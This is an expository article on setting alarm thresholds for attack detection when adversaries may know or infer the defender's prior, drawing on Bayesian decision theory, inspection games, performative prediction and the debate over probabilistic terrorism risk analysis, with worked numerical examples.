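# Detecting attacks when the attacker knows how unlikely you think they are

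## How a prior sets the threshold for an alarm

Attack detection means deciding, from imperfect evidence, whether someone is attacking. Airport screeners, bank fraud teams, arms inspectors and network operators all watch a stream of events, nearly all of them harmless, and choose which ones deserve an alarm. The defender makes this choice, and the adversary chooses whether, when and how to attack. Because attacks are rare, a sensible defender asks for strong evidence before raising an alarm. An adversary who knows this may attack precisely because moderate evidence will not be enough to raise one.

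Statistical decision theory gives the rule for how strong the evidence should be to justify an alarm. Game theory, the study of choices between parties who anticipate one another, covers how an attacker might respond to that rule. Much of the applied work is on intrusion detection systems, programs that monitor a computer or network and raise an alarm when activity looks like a break-in.

### Two hypotheses and two errors

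For each event the defender weighs two hypotheses: the event is harmless, or it is an attack. The evidence about the event, written x, may be a single suspicion score or a list of features, such as the length of a network connection and the number of failed logins. Two mistakes are possible. A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless event, and a miss is silence during an attack. The false alarm probability, P_FA, is the chance of an alarm when there is no attack. The detection probability, P_D, is the chance of an alarm when there is one, so the miss probability is 1 − P_D. (Writers on inspection use α for the false alarm probability and β for the miss probability.)

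A defender would like P_FA to be zero and P_D to be one, but can almost never have both. CREATE (2022), a centre for research on terrorism risk at the University of Southern California, points out that however accurate an algorithm for scoring airline passengers is, the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap. The defender has to set the alarm threshold somewhere in that overlap.

The natural quantity for setting the threshold is the likelihood ratio, f₁(x)/f₀(x), where f₁(x) is the probability of the evidence x under attack and f₀(x) is its probability when the event is harmless. Suppose that a login at three in the morning from an unfamiliar country occurs in 2% of break-ins and in 0.01% of ordinary sessions. Its likelihood ratio is 200, meaning that it is 200 times more probable in a break-in than in an ordinary session. The ratio measures only the strength of the evidence, so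 it would be the same if break-ins were a hundred times more common.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the false-alarm probability P_FA on the horizontal axis and the detection probability P_D on the vertical. Every ROC curve runs from (0, 0), where the defender never raises an alarm, to (1, 1), where the defender raises one for every event. Axelsson (1999) writes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a sound detector's curve bulges upwards without dips, because a defender could improve on any dip by choosing at random between the settings on either side of it.

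The curve shows the options available to the defender, but not how often attacks happen or how harmful mistakes are. The defender still has to choose a point on it.

### From the prior to the threshold

The threshold for an alarm depends on the prior and the costs of errors. The prior, p, is the probability of attack that the defender assumes before seeing the evidence. It ought to match the base rate, the actual share of events that are attacks. Let a false alarm cost C_FA, a miss cost C_miss, and a correct decision cost nothing.

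Now take one particular piece of evidence x. If the defender raises an alarm on it, the alarm is a mistake only when the event is harmless, so this choice adds C_FA · (1 − p) · f₀(x) to the expected cost. Silence is a mistake only when the event is an attack, and adds C_miss · p · f₁(x). The alarm is the cheaper choice when

C_miss · p · f₁(x) > C_FA · (1 − p) · f₀(x),

and rearranging gives the Bayes rule for detection: raise an alarm when

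f₁(x)/f₀(x) > (1 − p) · C_FA / (p · C_miss).

Nowak (2011) shows in *Introduction to Detection Theory* that a defender minimises the total expected loss by making the choice with the lower expected loss for each possible piece of evidence x, because the total is a sum over every x. He also allows correct decisions to carry losses, in which case the loss for each error becomes the wrong choice's loss minus the right one's. Lockhart (2001) gives the simpler form, in which only errors carry losses.

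The right-hand side is the odds against an attack multiplied by the loss from a false alarm relative to the loss from a miss. With even odds and equal losses, the threshold is 1, and the defender chooses the hypothesis that makes the evidence more probable. With p = 1/10,000 and equal losses, the threshold is 9,999. To lower it to 1, the defender would have to consider a miss 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

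Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked this through for a detector modelled on one from a 1998 test run for DARPA, the American defence research agency. They set the cost of a miss at 500 false alarms. At its strictest setting the detector catches 60% of attacks and flags 2 in 100,000 harmless sessions, so an alarm is 30,000 times more probable under attack than otherwise. That sounds decisive, yet if the prior is below about 6.7 in 100 million the best policy is never to respond to an alarm. If the prior is above about 0.7%, the best policy is to treat every session as an intrusion and ignore the detector's silence. In between, responding to alarms pays. The simulated traffic in the test contained 43 attacks in 660,000 sessions, or about 6.5 per 100,000, and for that prior the best setting catches 72% of attacks with 15 false alarms per 100,000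 harmless sessions. (The 43 attacks were part of a staged exercise, so the rate is a fact about the exercise and a weak guide to what real intruders do.)

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, show the same dependence geometrically by drawing lines of equal expected cost across the ROC graph. The slope of these lines is the threshold in the Bayes rule, and the best setting is the point where the highest line that reaches the curve touches it. As p falls, the lines steepen and the point of contact moves towards the corner where there are no alarms. If it reaches that corner, Cárdenas and his co-authors conclude that the defender should not use this detector in this environment. They make an exception for defenders for whom misses are far worse than false alarms, such as a government network with the staff to sort through the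 alarms.

### Why a low prior is reasonable against chance

Setting a high threshold for rare events is right when the events come from nature. A disease that affects one person in 10,000 does not become more common when doctors require strong evidence to diagnose it, so a doctor who uses the true rate as the prior will, over many patients, do the least harm that the test permits. Assuming a higher rate makes things worse on average, since the extra false alarms do more harm than the extra detections prevent. Fridrich's *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing (binary)* gives testing for diseases with well-known infection rates as a standard case where priors are available, and says the method does not apply to identifying a camera from the traces it leaves in its images.

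Most people intuitively trust an alarm too much. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the few who are ill. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare or common a condition is when interpreting a test result.

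Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon take the argument over from Axelsson and put round numbers on it. Let one event in 100,000 be an attack, and let the detector be flawless on attacks (P_D = 1) with a false alarm probability of 0.01. Among 100,000 events there will be one attack, which raises one alarm, and 99,999 harmless events, which raise about 1,000. So about one alarm in 1,000 is real. In symbols, the share of alarms that are real is

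p · P_D / (p · P_D + (1 − p) · P_FA).

When p is tiny the second term in the denominator dominates, and improving P_D hardly helps. Only a lower P_FA does.

Axelsson describes a small installation that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so p is 2 in 100,000. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, even a detector that misses nothing must keep its false alarm probability near 1 in 100,000. If it catches only 70% of attacks at that false alarm probability, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. If the false alarm probability rises to 1 in 1,000, the share is about 2% even when the detector misses nothing, and Axelsson expects that nobody will then care when the alarm goes off. Both the figures and this prediction are uncertain. The two intrusions a day are a guess that he calls reasonable, and in his 1999 version he describes the underlying probabilities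 as "presently subjective". His view of how staff react to false alarms relies on studies of power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

The arithmetic has held up better than the guesses. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) revisited it in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that false positives were still numerous, and called for analysts to study them as closely as real detections.

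Maximizing the share of alarms that are real can leave a defender with a detector that misses nearly every attack. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that this share is highest when the false alarm probability goes to zero, even if the detection probability goes to zero with it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the operator's dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The Bayes rule weighs the losses from false alarms and missed attacks, so a defender who follows it may be right to answer alarms even when nearly all of them are false.

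### A running example

A small invented case makes the quantities concrete. Its figures are plain arithmetic, not measurements from any published study.

A detector gives each event a score. For harmless events the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1; for attacks the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is again 1. A false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 100, and the defender's prior is p = 1/10,000. The Bayes rule then asks for a likelihood ratio above 9,999/100, or 99.99. For these two distributions the likelihood ratio at score x is e^(2x − 2), so the rule becomes a cut-off on the score itself:

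x > 1 + ½ · ln(99.99) ≈ 3.30.

A harmless event has about a 0.05% chance of scoring above the cut-off of 3.30, and an attack has about a 9.6% chance. A typical attack scores 2, well below the cut-off.

The best available rule misses nine attacks in ten. The comparison below shows the losses from the alternatives over a million events, assuming that 100 are attacks, as the prior implies.

| Cut-off on the score | False alarms | Attacks caught, of 100 | Total cost |
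|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 158,639 | 84 | 160,226 |
| 2.00 | 22,748 | 50 | 27,748 |
| 3.00 | 1,350 | 16 | 9,763 |
| 3.30 (Bayes rule) | 479 | 10 | 9,515 |
| 4.00 | 32 | 2 | 9,804 |
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

A defender who moves the cut-off to 1.00 catches 84 attacks but incurs seventeen times the loss incurred under the Bayes rule. At the Bayes cut-off, only about 2% of alarms are real, but that is enough to justify them. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, raising an alarm reduces the expected loss whenever the probability of attack, given the evidence, exceeds 1 in 101. Even so, the Bayes cut-off reduces the loss by only under 5% compared with switching the detector off.

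Each tenfold fall in the prior, p, raises the cut-off by about 1.15 points of score. With the same detector and the same costs, the detector catches 84% of attacks at a prior of 1/100, 44% at 1/1,000, 9.6% at 1/10,000, and less than 1% at 1/100,000. If the prior is right and attacks arrive by chance, each of these cut-offs is the correct one for its prior.

The example also needs an adversary. Cárdenas (2006), in his dissertation *Design and Evaluation of Decision Making Algorithms for Information Security*, asks that any security model state what the adversary knows, can do and wants. In the running example, the adversary knows the defender's prior, costs and score distributions. The adversary can attack or refrain, but cannot yet alter the score that an attack produces. The adversary gains 1 from an undetected attack, loses 1 from a detected attack and gets 0 for not attacking.

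### Equilibrium and commitment

When the adversary chooses the attack rate, the defender's best rule and the adversary's best action depend on each other. Two ideas from game theory describe how such a situation can settle, and a simpler version of the example shows both. In this version there is no score, and the defender either checks an event, which always exposes an attack, or lets it pass. The costs and gains are the same as before.

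| | Adversary attacks | Adversary refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Defender checks | Defender pays 0; adversary loses 1 | Defender pays 1; adversary gets 0 |
| Defender lets it pass | Defender pays 100; adversary gains 1 | Defender pays 0; adversary gets 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the defender always checks, the adversary doesn't attack. Checking is then a waste, so the defender stops. The adversary then attacks, and the defender wants to check again.

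An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly randomised, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Here both sides must randomise. The defender checks half the time, which makes the adversary's expected payoff from attacking zero. The adversary attacks with probability 1/101, which makes the defender's expected loss from an unnecessary check equal to the expected loss from a miss. This attack rate of about 1% is derived rather than assumed. It depends on the defender's losses, not the adversary's. If the loss from a miss were 1,000 instead of 100, the equilibrium attack rate would be 1/1,001.

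Commitment means that the defender announces a rule first and cannot go back on it. If the defender commits to checking slightly more than half of all events, attacking loses on average, so the adversary refrains. The defender's loss from the checks is then just over 0.5 per event, compared with about 0.99 in the equilibrium without commitment. Openness about the rule can therefore help the defender, provided that the defender is content for the adversary to know it. This benefit depends on the defender being unable to abandon the rule. When no attacks are coming, every check is wasted, so an adversary who suspects that the defender will quietly stop checking has reason to attack again. The literature on inspection games, which are contests of this form, calls commitment by the defender "inspector leadership".

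### What it means to know the prior

The simplest way for an adversary to learn the prior is to read it. A defender may print an estimate of the attack rate in a risk assessment, a budget request or a detector's documentation. In their adversarial analysis, Cárdenas and colleagues assume that the intruder knows the estimated base rate, the ROC curve, the chosen operating point and the costs. They consider it basic to any adversarial setting that the intruder knows whatever the defender knows about the environment and can reason about it equally well. Their intruder represents a population of attackers, whose average behaviour they examine in the worst case for the detector. This assumption about the intruder's knowledge is cautious, and for many defenders it will overstate what the typical attacker knows.

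An adversary can also infer the prior from behaviour. Axelsson repeats old security lore, which he traces to a 1948 source, that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm during normal working hours, because the guards are then used to false alarms and slow to respond. The burglar needs to know only when the guards discount alarms, not the probability they assign to a burglary. In the running example, an outsider could similarly estimate the cut-off by counting the defender's responses. If the defender responds to about 5 events in 10,000, and the outsider knows how harmless events score, he can infer that the cut-off is near 3.3.

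The adversary can estimate the threshold more directly by probing. They submit events that would do no harm if investigated, vary how suspicious the events look, and note which ones draw a response. Each probe narrows the range in which the threshold can lie. Probing takes time and may itself attract attention, and it works only if the adversary can see or guess that an alarm has gone off.

Neither counting nor probing reveals p itself, because the threshold depends on the prior and the costs together. A defender with a prior of 1/10,000 and a miss cost of 100 behaves almost exactly like one with a prior of 1/1,000 and a miss cost of 10, and an outsider who sees only the alarms cannot tell them apart. The adversary doesn't need to, because the chance of getting caught depends on where the threshold is, not why the defender set it there. A published prior, in turn, is of little use to an adversary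 who doesn't also know the costs and the score distributions. For an adversary deciding whether to attack, the prior therefore matters only as a way to work out the detection probability, which is 9.6% in the running example.

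## Deciding whether the prior describes chance or an opponent's choice

The rule that catches only 9.6% of attacks in the running example treats p = 1/10,000 as a fixed fact about the world, like the rate of a rare disease. Forecasting rain doesn't make it more likely, and a worn pump can fail whether or not an inspector is present. But a forecast of an attack can change what the attacker does, because the defender acts on the forecast and the attacker reacts to the defender. He may also wait until the inspector leaves, and he may know something the defender doesn't, such as which lock is broken.

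Risk analysts in the United States have argued for years about whether these differences call for a method other than probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear reactors and the Department of Homeland Security later applied to terrorism. The method usually multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and the harm from a successful attack. The first of these is the prior. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that a defender who estimates the prior as if attacks were accidents can end up worse protected.

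### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who has read the ranking. He carries out the third, because the defender has probably prepared for the top two and he thinks the bottom two are too hard. The two attacks that the experts thought most likely therefore have no chance of happening. No other ranking would have done better, because the attacker would carry out whichever attack the experts put third.

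Another attacker doesn't know which attack would work, so he attempts whichever one the experts rate most likely to succeed. The attack they rank first is therefore always the one that happens. Brown and Cox point out that a ranking produced by a random number generator would have been just as accurate, so the experts' perfect record is no evidence of skill.

The experts could have written the same ranking in both cases. Whether it turns out to be true depends on the attacker's rule for using it, which the experts could not learn by studying the targets. In both cases, the attacker must see the ranking, or at least infer it from where the guards stand.

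Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to terrorism. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that accurate forecasts can still exist (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). The idea behind the proof is simple when people's responses vary with the forecast without sudden jumps. As the published probability rises from 0 to 1, the true probability starts at or above it and ends at or below it, so the two must be equal at some point.

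An attacker need not respond smoothly, though. Suppose a port authority publishes a weekly probability of attack and posts guards whenever the figure is 20% or more. The attacker reads the bulletin and strikes whenever there are no guards, and only then. Any figure below 20% makes an attack certain, and any figure of 20% or above rules one out, so no single figure can match the actual probability of attack. But the authority can be right on average by publishing 19.9% in one week out of five, chosen at random, and 20% in the others. Attacks then occur in a fifth of all weeks, which is close to the average forecast.

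Perdomo shows that something like this trick is always available. His forecaster runs an algorithm designed to stay calibrated (events forecast at 20% happen about 20% of the time) even if an opponent picks the outcomes, then turns its outputs into a single randomised forecast. The method doesn't assume smoothness, and its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. However, it assumes that the forecast affects only the outcomes and not the evidence, so it doesn't cover an attacker who disguises his attack.

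Perdomo also shows that such accuracy may be of little use. The port's calibrated forecast is nearly the same every week, so it doesn't help distinguish weeks with attacks from weeks without. Its mean squared error is 0.16, as large as the variance of the outcomes. If the authority published 20% every week, the guards would always be on duty and no attack would ever come. That forecast would be too high every time, yet its mean squared error would be only 0.04. A forecaster judged on calibration would still prefer the first forecast, under which the port suffers ten attacks a year.

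Perdomo and colleagues gave a general theory of such problems in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that arise once it is in use. It is performatively optimal if no other model does better when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. At the port, "always 20%" is the best constant forecast, but it is not stable, because after a long quiet spell a forecast of zero fits the records better. An analyst who updates on those records will lower the figure, and the guards will go home. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes this kind of repeated updating as a cat-and-mouse game, which a stable model would prevent. But stability does not guarantee good performance, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model converge on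 the worst one available.

The theory's standard examples include disease forecasts that look wrong afterwards because people acted on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, also includes adversarial attacks on models. Much of the theory describes how the data shift without explaining why, which is a drawback for a defender. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the theory relies on smoothness assumptions rather than on the aims of the people who respond. Those assumptions poorly fit an attacker who switches from not attacking to attacking at a particular threshold.

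### An attacker who knows more than the defender

Keeping the forecast secret prevents an attacker from reacting to it. Brown and Cox also argue that a secret forecast can still mislead the defender, because the attacker bases his choice on his own information.

Their main example has two attack plans. Both sides know at the start that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can protect either heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one plan and cares only about success.

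On these facts the attacker should choose B, so a conventional analysis gives B an attack probability of 1 and puts all the protection there. Suppose, however, the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and uses it. With probability 0.4 he learns that it would fail, and tries A instead, which works 30% of the time. Defending B alone saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Splitting the defence saves an expected 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives. The conventional analysis therefore leads to the worse option even though the attacker has seen neither the forecast nor the defence.

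The better defence depends on how much the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox calculate the attack probabilities for three cases, and the expected losses below follow from their figures.

| What the attacker can find out | Chance he attempts A | Chance he attempts B | Expected deaths if the defender protects B | Expected deaths if the defender splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change his choice | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
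| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox use the term "uncertainty set" for the set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. They argue that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out has no basis for picking one row as the truth. They recommend robust optimisation, which here means choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the set. That is the split defence, whose worst-case expected loss is 144,000, compared with 342,000.

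If the attacker's research can only narrow B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, B remains the better plan whatever he finds. The research then does not help him, and the conventional advice to protect B is correct. If he can research both plans fully, he attempts fewer attacks, but every attack he attempts will work. The chance of a successful attack is then 72%, compared with 60% when he knows nothing extra, so expected deaths go up on Brown and Cox's own numbers. They nevertheless say that the defender's risk is lowest in this case, because the attacker sometimes gives up.

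The same example shows how the three-factor formula can mislead. An attacker who can test B attempts it only if it will succeed, so the probability that B succeeds given that he attempts it is 1. An expert asked how vulnerable the defender is to B would naturally answer 0.6, the figure both sides started with, and the formula would then put the expected deaths from B at 360,000 instead of 600,000. The formula is correct if everyone reads "given that it occurs" strictly, but then the expert has to know why the attack occurred.

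Patience has a similar effect. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the day's chance of success reaches a level he has set. If that chance were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100% each day, an attacker who insisted on at least 50% would wait two days on average and succeed 75% of the time. One who insisted on at least 90% would wait ten days on average and succeed 95% of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so inspecting them could not show which success rate to expect.

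Past data may not settle this question either. Brown and Cox invent a record of 2,111 attacks in which the defender sees only the totals, but the attackers know which of them belonged to an elite group.

| | Successes with plan A | Successes with plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

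Plan B works about twice as often as plan A for each group of attackers. Plan A looks more successful overall only because the elite attackers nearly always used it, a kind of reversal known as Simpson's paradox. From the bottom row, the defender wrongly concludes that A is about four times as dangerous as B and strengthens the defences against A. If this pushed every attacker over to B, and each group kept its success rate with B, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%.

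The example is somewhat contrived. The 91% figure comes from only eleven attacks, and elite attackers who knew that B worked better would need a reason to choose A a thousand times, perhaps that openings for B are rare. If so, they could not all switch to B. Still, the example shows that past success rates can mislead a defender who acts on them, and that collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

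### The case for ordinary probabilities

Brown and Cox were answering *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010). The argument had begun with the American government's first national Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, due in 2006, which used event trees. An event tree splits an attack into successive steps and assigns a probability to every branch. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, objected that terrorists watch defensive preparations and choose accordingly. The committee wanted the probabilities of terrorists' decisions to come from a model of those decisions. Ezell and von Winterfeldt defended the event-tree method in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk* (2009).

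Ezell and colleagues treat every probability as a degree of belief. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 5% is reporting a judgement based on the available evidence, just as an engineer does when estimating the chance that a valve will fail. They accept that the adversary adapts, so they assess probabilities conditional on a baseline of present defences and what is known about the terrorists' motives and abilities. When the defences change, the analyst reassesses. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and conditioning a judgement about a natural or engineered system.

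They also argue, on practical grounds, that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced it, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department thought the phrase meant much lower odds. When Kent asked his fellow authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

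The reassessment step is difficult because, according to Ezell and colleagues, it is next to impossible to tell whether a terrorist has noticed a new defence or changed his plans because of it. They therefore suggest showing decision makers the new estimate beside the baseline rather than in place of it. That is sensible, but it leaves decision makers with two numbers and no rule for choosing between them.

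Ezell and Collins replied to Brown and Cox in a letter to the journal, which Brown and Cox quote and answer in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). Ezell called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox respond that analysts cannot do this when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. Ezell also objected that toy examples don't show that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answer that a toy example is enough to refute a general claim.

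Each side is partly right. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that conditioning on an opponent is no different from conditioning on a valve. But it doesn't show how often or by how much the conventional method fails in practice, and neither side measured that. In the two-plan case, the loss from choosing wrongly was 36,000 lives out of 576,000, or about 6%.

Brown and Cox's reply about what analysts can know proves less than it seems to, because a defender who can't use the attacker's private knowledge can still average over what it might be. A defender unsure whether the attacker can test plan B can assign that a probability and weight the rows of the table accordingly. If the attacker can either learn nothing useful or test B, protecting B alone is the better choice when the probability that he can learn nothing useful is above 37.5%. If he can either learn nothing useful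 or test both plans, the threshold is about 77%. The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can estimate these probabilities confidently enough to rely on them.

Brown and Cox doubt that experts can reliably predict what foreign leaders and combatants will do. They cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts do slightly worse at this than random guessing. Ezell responded by citing a forecasting system built for DARPA, with targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. According to the evaluation that Brown and Cox quote, simple models came close to those targets largely by repeating the previous period's values. A model that only does this misses every start and end of a conflict. Similarly, always forecasting "no attack" would be right on nearly every day but would miss every attack.

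### Deriving the probability from the attacker's decision

Brown and Cox say that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, and should do so more often. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, had already proposed a way to calculate the probability of attack from such a model. Adversarial risk analysis keeps the defender's subjective probabilities, as Ezell and colleagues would wish, but applies them to the attacker's aims, beliefs and resources.

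The simplest version has the defender move first and the attacker respond after seeing the defence. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, lay out the procedure:

1. The defender writes down the attacker's decision problem for one possible defence: the attacks open to him, their chances of success as he sees them, and what each outcome is worth to him.
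2. The defender doesn't know these quantities, so she gives each a probability distribution.
3. A computer draws a value for each quantity and finds the attack that would suit that attacker best. It repeats this many times.
4. The share of draws in which a given attack comes out best is the probability of that attack, given that defence.
5. After doing the same for every other defence, she picks the one with the highest expected value to her.

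The procedure gives a separate attack probability for every defence. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) likewise argues that risk formulas in general must make the probability of the event conditional on the defender's actions once an intelligent adversary is watching.

A variation on the running example shows how much the base rate of attacks can depend on the defender's cut-off. Suppose that one event in 5,000 gives an adversary an opportunity to attack. He gains 1 if nobody notices. The defender doesn't know how much he would lose if caught, and thinks that any figure between 0 and 20 is equally likely. At the Bayes cut-off of 3.30, the detector catches 9.6% of attacks, so attacking is worthwhile if he would lose less than about 9.4. The probability of that is 47%, which makes the attack rate roughly 1 in 10,600, close to the defender's original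 prior. At a cut-off of 2.00, the detector catches half of all attacks, the probability that attacking is worthwhile drops to 5%, and the attack rate falls to 1 in 100,000.

The procedure gets harder when neither side sees the other's move. The defender must then guess what the attacker expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on indefinitely. Rios and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information to add, and use a deliberately uninformative distribution there. In their numerical example, the attacker has an 80% chance of being a type that analyses the defender's problem and a 20% chance of being a type whose reasoning she can describe less well. After 1,000 draws, one defence has an expected value of 77 and the other 15, a gap large enough that the first would still be better even with considerable error in the inputs. Banks,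 Gallego and colleagues (2020) add in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that people in experiments rarely reason more than two levels deep.

Game theory is the obvious alternative, and Banks and colleagues explain why they don't simply use it. An equilibrium usually requires each side to know the other's aims and beliefs, and to know that the other knows them, but opponents in security conceal their aims and beliefs. Equilibrium analysis also tends to assume a ruthless and tirelessly logical enemy, so it recommends expensive protection against people who may be neither. Banks and colleagues don't consider any of these criticisms decisive.

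Banks and colleagues' own method depends on its model of the attacker. They distinguish uncertainty about what the attacker wants from uncertainty about how he decides, which they call concept uncertainty. The attacker who picks the middle of the ranking is an example of concept uncertainty. A defender who had never thought of such a person would give him a probability of zero, and no number of draws would correct that. Banks and colleagues also say that the attack probability is the hardest input to obtain, however the defender estimates it. Their method adds a probability that changes when the defence changes, and assumptions that a critic can inspect one at a time.

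### Which parts of the prior are chance

Most real priors are mixtures. Some of the harmful events in a network's records are faults, some come from people trying the same attack on every address they can find, and a few come from someone who has studied this particular network. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) also allows for different kinds of opponent, including some who behave at random. The defender can therefore split the prior into parts and ask two questions about each. Would this rate change if the alarm threshold changed or the forecast became public? Could whoever is behind these events know something about their chance of success that the defender doesn't, and act on it? If the answer to both is no, a count of past cases is a fair guide to future ones.

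For accidents, the prior clearly describes chance. A misconfigured program that floods a server behaves the same way whatever cut-off the defender has chosen, and it has no private information to exploit.

Unskilled attackers can mostly be treated as chance too, as long as they really are indiscriminate. For an opponent who does not reason strategically, Banks and colleagues take the attack probability from historical data or expert opinion, as one would for equipment failure. But the defender should count these attackers separately from skilled ones. Brown and Cox's table of successes went wrong because it combined two groups who chose their plans differently. The rate also needs regular updating, since a new tool can change the behaviour of thousands of unskilled attackers in a week.

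Opponents who cannot observe the defender are a harder case. If they cannot learn the threshold, moving it will not change how often they attack, at least until the survivors notice that they keep getting away with it. To that extent, the defender may treat their rate of attack as chance, but not their choice of target. The attacker in the two-plan example had seen nothing of the defence and still upset the forecast by researching plan B. The defender also needs grounds for believing that opponents cannot observe the defence, because an outsider can estimate the threshold by counting how often anyone responds to an alarm.

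Anyone who can watch or probe the defender, or read its documents, fails the first question. A count of their past attacks shows what they chose to do under the old rule, and may not predict what they would do under a new one. The defender needs a model of how they decide, or at least a range of attack rates wide enough to include what they could do if they tried.

The range can be wide. In the running example, the prior of 1/10,000 means 10 attacks per 100,000 events. Suppose that 9 of those attacks come from indiscriminate attackers and 1 from people who watch the defender, and that the watchers could attack in 100 of the 100,000 events if it suited them. The true rate could then be anywhere from 9 to 109 per 100,000, and the records are evidence only for the 9. The Bayes rule sets the cut-off at 3.36 and catches 9% of attacks at the bottom of that range, compared with a cut-off of 2.11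 and 46% of attacks at the top.

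## Working out what an adversary gains from knowing the prior

A defender who thinks the attack rate could be anywhere from 9 to 109 per 100,000 needs to know whether her own threshold would push the rate towards the top of that range. That depends on how worthwhile attacking is for an adversary who understands the threshold. She can work this out from the numbers she used to set the threshold and an estimate of what the adversary stands to gain and lose.

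### The exposure calculation

For the running example, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Find the Bayes threshold. For the prior of 1/10,000, it is a score of 3.30.
2. Read off the detection probability, which is 9.6%.
3. Compute the adversary's expected payoff. He gains 1 with probability 0.904 and loses 1 with probability 0.096, which comes to about +0.81.
4. Find his best reply. Refraining pays 0, so he attacks whenever he can.
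5. Recompute the defender's cost. Each attack costs her 0.904 × 100, or about 90.

The defender's exposure is her expected loss per event once the adversary has made this best reply. She had planned on losing about 0.0095 per event, with 0.0090 from attacks (1 in 10,000 events, at a loss of 90 each) and 0.0005 from false alarms. She had the loss per attack right but underestimated the number of attacks. If a share r of events are attacks, she loses about 0.0005 + 90r per event. An adversary who can attack in one event in 1,000, and always does, raises her loss to about 0.091 per event, nearly ten times what she planned for.

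Correcting the threshold afterwards recovers only part of this loss. Over a million events, she lost about 90,800 to the 1,000 attacks and the false alarms. If she had known the new rate and set the Bayes cut-off for it, she would have lost about 71,700, assuming the adversary kept attacking. Most of the extra loss comes from attacks he would not have made if the odds had been against him.

The table repeats the calculation for four priors.

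| Prior | Cut-off | Attacks caught | Adversary's payoff per attack | Defender's loss per event if the prior is right | Defender's loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.99 | 84% | −0.69 | 0.316 | 16 |
| 1/1,000 | 2.15 | 44% | +0.12 | 0.072 | 56 |
| 1/10,000 | 3.30 | 9.6% | +0.81 | 0.0095 | 90 |
| 1/100,000 | 4.45 | 0.7% | +0.99 | 0.0010 | 99 |

As the prior falls, the defender's planned loss shrinks by a factor of about 300, while each attack becomes six times as damaging. A manager who looks only at the planned loss will think the defender's position is improving. Attacking becomes worthwhile when the prior drops below about 1/740, the point at which the detector catches half of all attacks. Below 1/10,000, further drops gain the adversary little because the detector already misses nearly every attack.

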